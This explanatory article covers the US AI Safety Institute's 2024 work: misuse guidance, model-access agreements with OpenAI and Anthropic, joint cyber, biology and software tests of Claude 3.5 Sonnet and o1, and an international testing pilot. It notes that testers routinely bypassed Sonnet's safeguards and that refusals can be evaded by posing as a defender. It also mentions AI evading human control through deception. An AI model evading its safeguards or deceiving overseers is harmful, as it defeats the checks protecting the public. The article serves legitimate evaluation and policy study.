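# The US AI Safety Institute in 2024: guidance, company agreements, joint model tests and funding

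## How the institute was founded and staffed, and what its draft guidance asked of developers

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small office of the US Commerce Department that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance for the companies that build them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement agency. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. In 2024, its first full year, it hired its leaders, published draft guidance on misuse and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models, all on a budget of about $10 million. NIST announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it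 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Why a measurement agency got the job

NIST, founded in 1901, keeps the country's physical measurement standards and writes technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity. It is not a regulator and cannot license an AI model, fine the developer or demand the developer's records. In January 2023 it had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

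Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Secretary work that suited NIST. Section 4.1(a)(ii) called for guidelines to help developers run red-teaming tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Writing a good test procedure requires expertise in measurement but no enforcement power. But developers could ignore the guidelines or refuse to hand over a model, and NIST could not compel them to cooperate.

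The order does not mention a safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US institute on November 1, 2023, as governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, where the British government launched its own institute.

### The leaders, and the dispute over Paul Christiano

Raimondo named the institute's first two leaders on February 7, 2024, in a release that NIST published as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, a special assistant to the president for economic policy, became director, and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, became chief technology officer. Kelly said the tasks in the executive order would come first, but also described the institute as "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

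Five more appointments followed on April 16, the date on NIST's copy of the announcement. The full text, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, sets out their duties:

- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, would design and run tests of the most advanced models, looking for capabilities that bear on national security. Christiano had led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models with human intentions, and had then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit.
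- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, would shape the institute's strategy. Russell, an anthropologist by training, had managed research programs for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, came from another Commerce agency, the Economic Development Administration.
- Rob Reich, senior advisor, was a Stanford political scientist on leave and would handle relations with civil society groups.
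- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, came from the White House office that coordinated AI policy.

Christiano's appointment drew opposition before it was official. On March 7, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into AI risk, would damage the institute's objectivity. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources, enough to suggest real unhappiness inside the agency but not to show how widespread it was. In the same story, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as qualified for some of the work the order had assigned.

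Press coverage of Christiano's appointment focused on his forecasts. SiliconANGLE, in *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024), used the word "doomer" in its headline and wrote that he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50%. It did not mention that this estimate was conditional on AI systems reaching human level. In the 2023 podcast interview where he gave "50/50" odds of doom shortly after that point, Christiano also gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

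Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation a month later. He remained a senior technical advisor at NIST but promised to stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

In February 2024 the Commerce Department set up a consortium of more than 200 organizations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, to contribute expertise to the institute's work on guidelines and testing. In May the institute published a short strategic vision with three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread safe practices, and to support the institutions and communities that work on safety. Its first substantial product followed in July.

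### The July 2024 draft

On July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order, the institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered NIST AI 800-1, for public comment. It was one of five products the Commerce Department announced that day, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

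The executive order supplied the definition in the title. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- is useful across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

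The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses, because users may get around those safeguards.

The guidance covers only misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Bias, factual errors and accidents fall outside it. This leaves an odd gap, because a model that deceives its overseers fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the guidance offers little about such models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI escaping human control, welcomed the draft, but its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) noted a need for later guidance on accidents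 and misalignment.

US AISI organized its advice under seven objectives. Each has suggested practices, 21 in total across the seven, and a list of documents a company could produce to show what it had done.

1. Anticipate potential misuse risk. The developer draws up "threat profiles", each naming a dangerous capability, the people who might exploit it and what they would do with it. It estimates how much the model would add to the tools those people already have. It also forecasts the model's capabilities before building it, by comparison with similar models.
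2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk. For each threat profile the developer sets a level of risk that it considers unacceptable, weighing benefits against harms, and plans the security and safeguards needed to stay below it. The company chooses the level itself.
3. Manage the risks of model theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameter values that training produces, can run it without the developer's controls. If theft would create too much risk, the developer should adjust or halt development until its security is good enough.
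4. Measure the risk of misuse. Cheap automated tests come first, and costlier ones follow if the cheap ones are inconclusive or worrying. Independent red teams then try to defeat the safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deployment. "Deployment" here covers both access through the developer's servers and publication of the weights. The developer needs evidence that its safeguards work, should consider leaving a margin for error, and otherwise modifies, delays or cancels the release.
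6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment. This means monitoring use, rehearsing responses to incidents, protecting employees who report problems, promising not to sue good-faith researchers, and paying bounties for flaws.
7. Provide appropriate transparency. The developer publishes regular reports, shares incidents with public databases, and discloses its practices to independent parties who are free to expose failings.

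The scheme depends on measurement at nearly every step, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that the measurements were poor. A model can look dangerous on an easy-to-run benchmark but prove harmless in a realistic test. Few methods existed for checking whether safeguards would hold up in practice. Someone planning a biological attack would also need materials and equipment that a chatbot cannot supply, so even an accurate capability score leaves the danger uncertain.

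### What the commenters wanted

The first comment period closed on September 9, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*. Industry's main criticism was that the measurements were weak. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, addressed its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) to Kelly. SIIA wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever the institute could offer no technical guidance on carrying it out, and objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

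The July advice was hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Much of it depends on the developer being able to monitor how customers use the model, suspend accounts or withdraw a version, which isn't possible once someone runs a copy on their own computer. US AISI acknowledged the problem and suggested that these developers consider other ways to detect misuse and use what they learn to shape later releases. It also warned that publishing weights severely limits a developer's ability to withdraw a model. To supporters of open models, this could look like advice written for closed companies that judged open ones unfavorably for being unable to follow it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, began its comment by citing a recent Federal Trade Commission statement in favor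 of open-weight models.

If a published model adds little to what criminals can already find, losing control of it does little harm, and the benefits to researchers and small firms should outweigh that harm. But if it adds a lot, no later safeguard can undo the release. Which is true of a given model is an empirical question, so much of the argument was about "marginal risk", the extra danger compared with existing tools.

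Other commenters addressed who should be responsible for managing misuse risk, and when. The July draft focused on a model's first developer and mentioned cloud providers and firms that build applications on the model mainly to exclude them. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked the institute to consider networks of interacting AI systems, where misuse of one can cascade to others. It also wanted the guidance to separate predictable risks from those that depend on how people use a model, which would give more weight to the setting in which a model is used. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, responded to the draft by proposing that its objectives be reordered to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

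### What the second draft changed

The institute released a much longer version of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on January 15, 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first version. The main revisions it lists are more emphasis on marginal risk, advice that open-model developers could use, a section on the supply chain, and new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of the alliance's recommendations.

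Comparing the two texts gives more detail on open weights and the supply chain, and shows four changes missing from NIST's list.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to safeguards, in light of the company's risk tolerance |
| Release when risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
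| Last resort during development | Possibly do not develop the model at all | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
| Disclosure of practices | To independent parties able to expose failings | To other developers, deployers and similar parties, as appropriate |
| Open weights | Consider when publication is appropriate | Consider offering the model through the company's servers first; keep a channel for misuse reports after publication |
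| Other actors | Named, but outside the focus | Suggested steps for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |

Most of these edits loosen the advice. The change to the thresholds matters most, because outsiders can hold a company to an unacceptable level of risk that it wrote down in advance. A mapping from capabilities to safeguards is easier to revise when a release date is close. But the second draft is far more usable, because the appendices show what the steps would involve for a particular kind of attack.

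### One threat from forecast to monitoring

The cyber appendix contains the elements of a scenario in which a ransomware group might use a new model to find and exploit weaknesses in software, though it does not combine them into a single example.

The developer starts by forecasting how a new model could be misused. It checks whether criminals have benefited from "proxy models", which are comparable models already in use. Then it breaks a possible attack into steps and asks which ones the new model could speed up, make more likely to succeed, or open to people who lack the skill today.

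Next it puts a number on the danger. For common crimes the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested starting from the harm they already do, the baseline *B*. Suppose the model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attack requires. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so a group can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in step, total harm becomes 1.25*B*, and the marginal risk is

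1.25*B* − *B* = 0.25*B*.

For a type of crime that costs its victims $1 billion a year, that would be another $250 million. The institute warned that this proportional estimate could be too high, because the extra targets may be harder to break into than the usual ones, or too low, because cheaper attacks may draw in new criminals. For rare disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, it suggested multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood that the model causes.

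The next step is measurement. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Exercises borrowed from human competitions are small puzzles with guaranteed solutions, so a high score does not show that the model could break into a real company. A low score is more informative, because a model that does worse than those already available to the public probably adds little to what criminals can do. Testers must also try hard to get the best out of the model, giving it debuggers and other tools an expert would have, because criminals will do the same. They should tune this setup on practice tasks kept separate from the real test, and check that the answers were not in the model's training data.

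If the model does well, the developer has to decide about release. Training it to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because a criminal can pose as a programmer who wants to fix the flaw. One option is a staged release that gives verified defenders access first, so they can repair weaknesses before attackers look for them. The institute cautioned that many organizations install fixes slowly and that some old systems can no longer receive them. The developer weighs the remaining risk and may add a margin of safety for tricks that attackers discover later.

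After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time. If it has published the weights, it must rely on outside evidence such as security advisories, news reports and online forums. In both cases, the company uses the findings in its forecast for the next model, replacing some of the guesses in the first calculation.

### No final version

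The institute released the second draft five days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order. According to the Federal Register notice, as reproduced by FR Tracker, the draft responded to section 4.1(a)(ii) of that order. The comment period stayed open until March 15, 2025, and submissions continued after the revocation. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a submission from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology that draws on its reports about malicious use and openness, is dated March 14.

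No final version of the guidance appears to have followed the second draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's list of publications, *Guidelines* (2024), ends with that draft and was last updated on January 17, 2025. The guidance was most likely left unfinished because the executive order was revoked, though the draft also cited a 2020 law on AI research and an October 2024 national security memorandum.

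NIST has since extended the series to narrower subjects with AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. On November 24, 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The measurement appendix of January 2025 had already included uplift studies among its methods. These studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

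## The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the joint tests with the UK institute

In its draft guidance, US AISI asked companies to test their own models for dangerous abilities. It also wanted to test models itself before the public could use them, but no law entitled it to early access, so it needed the companies' agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024. By the end of the year, US AISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had tested one new model from each company.

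### What the companies agreed to

NIST announced the agreements on August 29, 2024. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, which states how two parties intend to cooperate and usually has no legal force. The memoranda gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release. They also provided for joint research on measuring models' abilities and risks, and on reducing those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the agreements went further than the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because government staff would examine the models themselves.

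NIST published a press release about the memoranda but not their text. Outsiders therefore do not know which models counted as "major", how many weeks of access the institute could expect, or whether a company could object to the publication of results.

The UK institute took part under an earlier memorandum, which the US and British governments signed on April 1, 2024. They promised to share information and exchange expert staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024) reports that they also planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model. UK AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and passed the results to the US government. The August memoranda then let US AISI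 test unreleased models itself.

### Access without a veto

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, asked what would happen if the institute told a company "don't release". Under the publicly known terms, the company could release the model anyway. US AISI could publish its objections or alert other agencies, but a company that disliked the publicity might then withhold its next model from testing. This dependence on voluntary access gave the institute a reason to be lenient.

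The alternative in 2024, however, was no access. Under the memoranda, government testers got access to a new model in less than two months. In Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised the institute's expertise in testing, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon hoped the work would become a framework for the rest of the world. Their praise is weak evidence for the voluntary approach, since a company that would rather avoid regulation has reason to support it. A better argument is that testers need the developer to supply an early version and explain its faults, and a company acting under legal compulsion may do no more than the minimum.

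The memoranda therefore helped the government learn about new models, but gave it no way to act on what it learned. Ball's question has not been tested publicly, because neither institute reported advising against a release. A government that wants to restrict a model can also look for other powers. In 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

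### The terms of 2026

On May 5, 2026, the office, by then called CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

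CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that the public had not seen. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. These versions test ability better, because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, a national security group.

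The stated aims include "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company can still decline the advice. NIST again described the terms without publishing them. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It also had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the next month.

### How a test ran

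The two joint tests of 2024 covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and findings. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI described a procedure that went roughly as follows:

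1. The company gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period before release.
2. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results for signs that something other than the model's ability was holding it back.
3. They fixed the prompts and the software around the model.
4. They ran the full set of tests.
5. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and shared their initial findings with the company before release.
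6. They published a summary and a technical report after release.

The o1 test needed an extra round because faults remained after the full run. Staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

The two institutes published their results four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, going by the date of NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In o1's system card, the safety document for the model, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' evaluations but did not include the results.

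Many of the tests used the model as an agent, meaning that it took a series of actions with software tools instead of answering once. In a typical British cyber task, a capture-the-flag exercise, the prompt contained little more than a web address and an instruction to find the flag. The testers' program sent the model this prompt with a list of tools. The model replied with a command, such as one to fetch the page. The program ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to a record of the steps so far, and sent the record back to the model. This loop continued until the model submitted the flag or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, Python, and Ghidra, a program for analyzing compiled software.

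### One success in ten

US AISI's main cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each model tried each challenge ten times, with up to 100 messages per attempt. If *s* is the number of successes on a challenge, the two headline measures are

Pass@1 = the average of *s*/10 over the 40 challenges

Pass@10 = the share of the 40 challenges where *s* is at least 1.

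In a cryptography challenge called "noisy-crc", for example, o1 found the flag in one of its ten attempts. That counts as 10% in the Pass@1 average but as fully solved under Pass@10. Over all 40 challenges, o1 scored 34.5% on Pass@1 and 45% on Pass@10.

The institutes preferred Pass@10 for tasks where a user can easily check whether the model has succeeded, since that user can keep trying. It suits cases where an attacker can fail nine times without consequence, but Pass@1 is the better guide if a failed attempt would alert the victim.

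### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 Cybench challenges (32.5%) on Pass@10. The best reference model, an already available model given the same test, solved 14 (35%). On Pass@1, Sonnet was very slightly ahead. US AISI judged both differences to be within measurement error.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which makes it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. Experts rated each challenge's difficulty by the kind of person who could solve it. At the "technical non-expert" level, such as a software engineer who knows little about security, the upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges and the older one 82%. At the "apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), the upgraded model solved 36% and the older one 29%. There were only 14 apprentice challenges, so this gap is also just one challenge.

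British staff then tried helping the model with tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. In one task, the model reliably found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the central cryptographic flaw, even with hints. In another, staff gave it the correct strategy and some skeleton code, and it still failed to write a working attack. These trials usefully supplement the scores because a criminal with some skill would work alongside the model.

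For software and AI development, US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve another machine-learning model. The scoring places each result between a simple baseline and the best known human result:

score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline).

If the baseline classifies 60% of images correctly and the best human entry classifies 90%, an agent that reaches 75% scores 50%. Sonnet's average score was 57% and the best reference model's was 48%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

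The biology test drew on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than PhD-level experts in every category except reading tables from papers. US AISI then gave it Python with biology software for two categories, because the experts had been free to use tools there. The tools raised its score slightly above the experts' on 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, but made no clear difference on 33 questions about planning molecular cloning. Testing only without tools would therefore have missed an ability that ordinary users could bring out with free software. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results.

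Both institutes also found that users could routinely get around the tested version of Sonnet's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes this as consistent with earlier research on other models.

### o1, December 2024

The second test left out safeguards and covered the other three subjects. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave it 45% on Cybench, against 35% for the best reference model. The standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary with a different selection of tasks, were about 8 points. For o1 the figure follows from the 40 tasks and the 45% score:

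√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08.

A lead of 10 points is not much larger than that. But the models took the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is fairer. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved 18 in total, and the upgraded Sonnet solved 14. If two equally able models differ on four tasks, the same model will solve all four one time in eight. So o1 was probably better at this test, but chance could explain the result.

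No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read transcripts of the attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might be able to do in real operations. The published results contain only the scores.

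o1 looked less impressive elsewhere. It scored 48% on MLAgentBench, with the best reference model at 49%, and solved half of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, where Sonnet solved two thirds. In biology it stayed below the human experts in four of the five categories US AISI tested, though on cloning it matched them when US AISI took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. US AISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that eliminating wrong options had helped. Many of the new errors were tiny, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379.

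Some of the weak results may be due to the version of o1 that OpenAI supplied, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. On one British test, which checks whether an agent notices that a tool is faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview, an earlier version already on sale. A drop that large in a newer model is hard to explain by reasoning ability alone.

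| Test | Sonnet, November report | Best reference model, November report | o1, December report | Sonnet, December report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber, non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

o1 has two entries because the two institutes gave its apprentice score as 46% in their summary, level with Sonnet, and as 36% in the results section, 10 points behind. Solving six of the 13 apprentice tasks listed in the results section would give 46%, but no whole number of tasks would give 36%, so the lower figure is probably the mistake. It may have come from o1's score on finding apprentice-level vulnerabilities, which was also 36%.

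Sonnet's scores also changed between the reports, although the model was nominally the same. The number of apprentice tasks dropped from 14 to 13. On MLAgentBench, US AISI raised the limit from 60 messages to 100 and the number of attempts from five to ten. Sonnet's score on that benchmark fell by 8 points, and the older Sonnet's fell from 48% to 30%. The institutes acknowledged in the o1 report that the error bars don't include this kind of variation. Since a change of setup can move a score by 18 points, a lead of 9 or 10 points in a single report is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

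### Why neither report gave a verdict

Both technical reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. One reason is that the tests measured abilities, while risk also depends on many other factors. US AISI said it remained uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk, and suggested uplift studies of laboratory work. Its biology questions also concerned ordinary research rather than weapons.

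Low scores are not conclusive either. The institutes had limited time, used one simple agent design and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Most of its challenges were at the two lowest skill levels, and none represented the work of a state-backed hacking team. Real users would have months to find better ways of using the model, and the version they received could differ from the one the institutes had tested.

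The lack of a verdict also suited an office without regulatory powers. Judging a model unsafe would have immediately raised Ball's question, while judging it safe would have given the company an official endorsement based on a few weeks' work. The drawback is that neither institute specified in advance what score would be alarming. Readers learned how Sonnet and o1 compared with models already on sale, which helps in assessing the marginal risk of releasing them, but not how capable a model would have to be before the institutes objected.

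### The British tests in 2026

In the 2024 tests, Sonnet and o1 each failed every attack-planning and attack-execution task at apprentice level or above. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that the network had no defenders and that a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

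British access to American models has since become less certain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's summary of Politico's reporting. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. OpenAI evidently still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but it is unclear whether an American review came first.

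## The international network and the TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, US AISI became chair of two groups, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the TRAINS taskforce. The network's ten members aimed to agree on how to test AI models. TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security, connected the institute with experts in US defense, intelligence and nuclear agencies.

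### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the European Union proposed the network at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition" to develop it but set no date, budget or rules. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

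Nine of the network's ten founding members had signed in Seoul. The tenth was Kenya, which Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank. Germany and Italy did not become founding members. Experts from the ten members first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, together with AI developers, academics and civil society groups.

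The members' mission statement named four areas of work, which appear in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*:

- research on AI safety;
- best practices for testing models;
- common approaches, for example to interpreting test results; and
- global inclusion and the sharing of information.

They also endorsed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which the EU's AI Office had coordinated with the UK. According to the statement, assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder (also drawing on people outside government and industry), iterative (repeated as models change) and reproducible. The most demanding of these, "actionable", means that results should lead to proportionate safeguards, for example because the assessor compares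 them with a risk level set in advance. The US-UK report on Sonnet, published the same week, contained no preset risk level.

Governments and foundations pledged money for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound, video and text. The main concerns were fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse imagery.

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | $3.8 million in fiscal year 2025 |
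| Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 in 2025 |

The official total of "more than $11 million" counts one year of the Australian and Korean funding, which gives $11.27 million. Counting all four years of the Korean funding would bring it to $16.67 million. USAID's funding also covered general work on safe AI in its partner countries, so the amount for synthetic content alone was smaller.

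### The Llama 3.1 pilot

US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute ran the network's first joint test in October and November 2024. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights, which any member could run without negotiating access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public benchmarks:

- GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. The score is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct number.
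- SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short passages, including some that the passage cannot answer. It tests whether a model invents an answer when it should admit that there is none.
- MMMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 14 languages.

The members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. The benchmarks were still useful because the institutes were comparing their own methods rather than models. An easy test even helps with this, because an unexpectedly low score suggests a fault in the procedure.

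| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore and the US used the same eight problems, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. Staff exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. The institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. A model cut off mid-calculation scores zero on a problem it may have been about to solve. A program that takes the last number in a reply will record "$18, or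 $9 per child" as 9.

The error bars gave no warning of this. The UK's margin of ±0.6 points is what chance alone would produce on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions:

√(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319) ≈ 0.006.

Singapore's first score was lower than the UK's by about eight times that margin. Correcting the fault raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 questions.

SQuAD2.0 produced a disagreement that debugging could not remove, because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

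F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the correct answer is "heavy rain" and the model writes "heavy rain in spring". Half its words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. A model can lose points for wordiness, so instructions about how to answer can matter as much as understanding the passage.

US AISI spent extra time improving its prompt and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK institute's. Because it changed both the instructions and the reasoning, the result does not show how much each contributed. Both scores are valid, but the US score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, while the UK score is closer to what a user might get from a simple request. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of scores from different prompts and the choices behind them.

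Only US AISI ran MMMLU. Llama scored highest in English and much lower in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were always in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages. Members suggested writing examples in each language with the help of native speakers.

They also discussed preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods before seeing any results. This would have exposed the different length limits at the start, but it would not have settled which SQuAD2.0 prompt to use, because that depends on what the testers want to know.

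### Doubts about the network

The members had very unequal resources. Three institutes did the testing, while Kenya had given no details of an institute and Australia announced one only in November 2025. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the network to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and gained from collaboration. Language testing fits that advice well. For example, Kenya could supply Swahili speakers without first building a large technical staff.

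Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted that China was also absent, although it had attended the 2023 summit in Britain. A small group of friendly governments can share sensitive findings more easily, but other countries will not automatically adopt its methods. Germany and Italy were excluded too, but this mattered less because the EU represented them. Scientists from other nonmember governments could attend the San Francisco meeting.

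Membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was also not binding. The network's risk statement left members free to "conduct, apply, and adapt" assessments under their own rules. The pilot showed that voluntary cooperation can be useful, since sharing code was enough to find a serious scoring fault within weeks. It is weaker evidence that cooperation would help if a test revealed a dangerous model, because no member had promised to act on the result.

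### From safety to measurement

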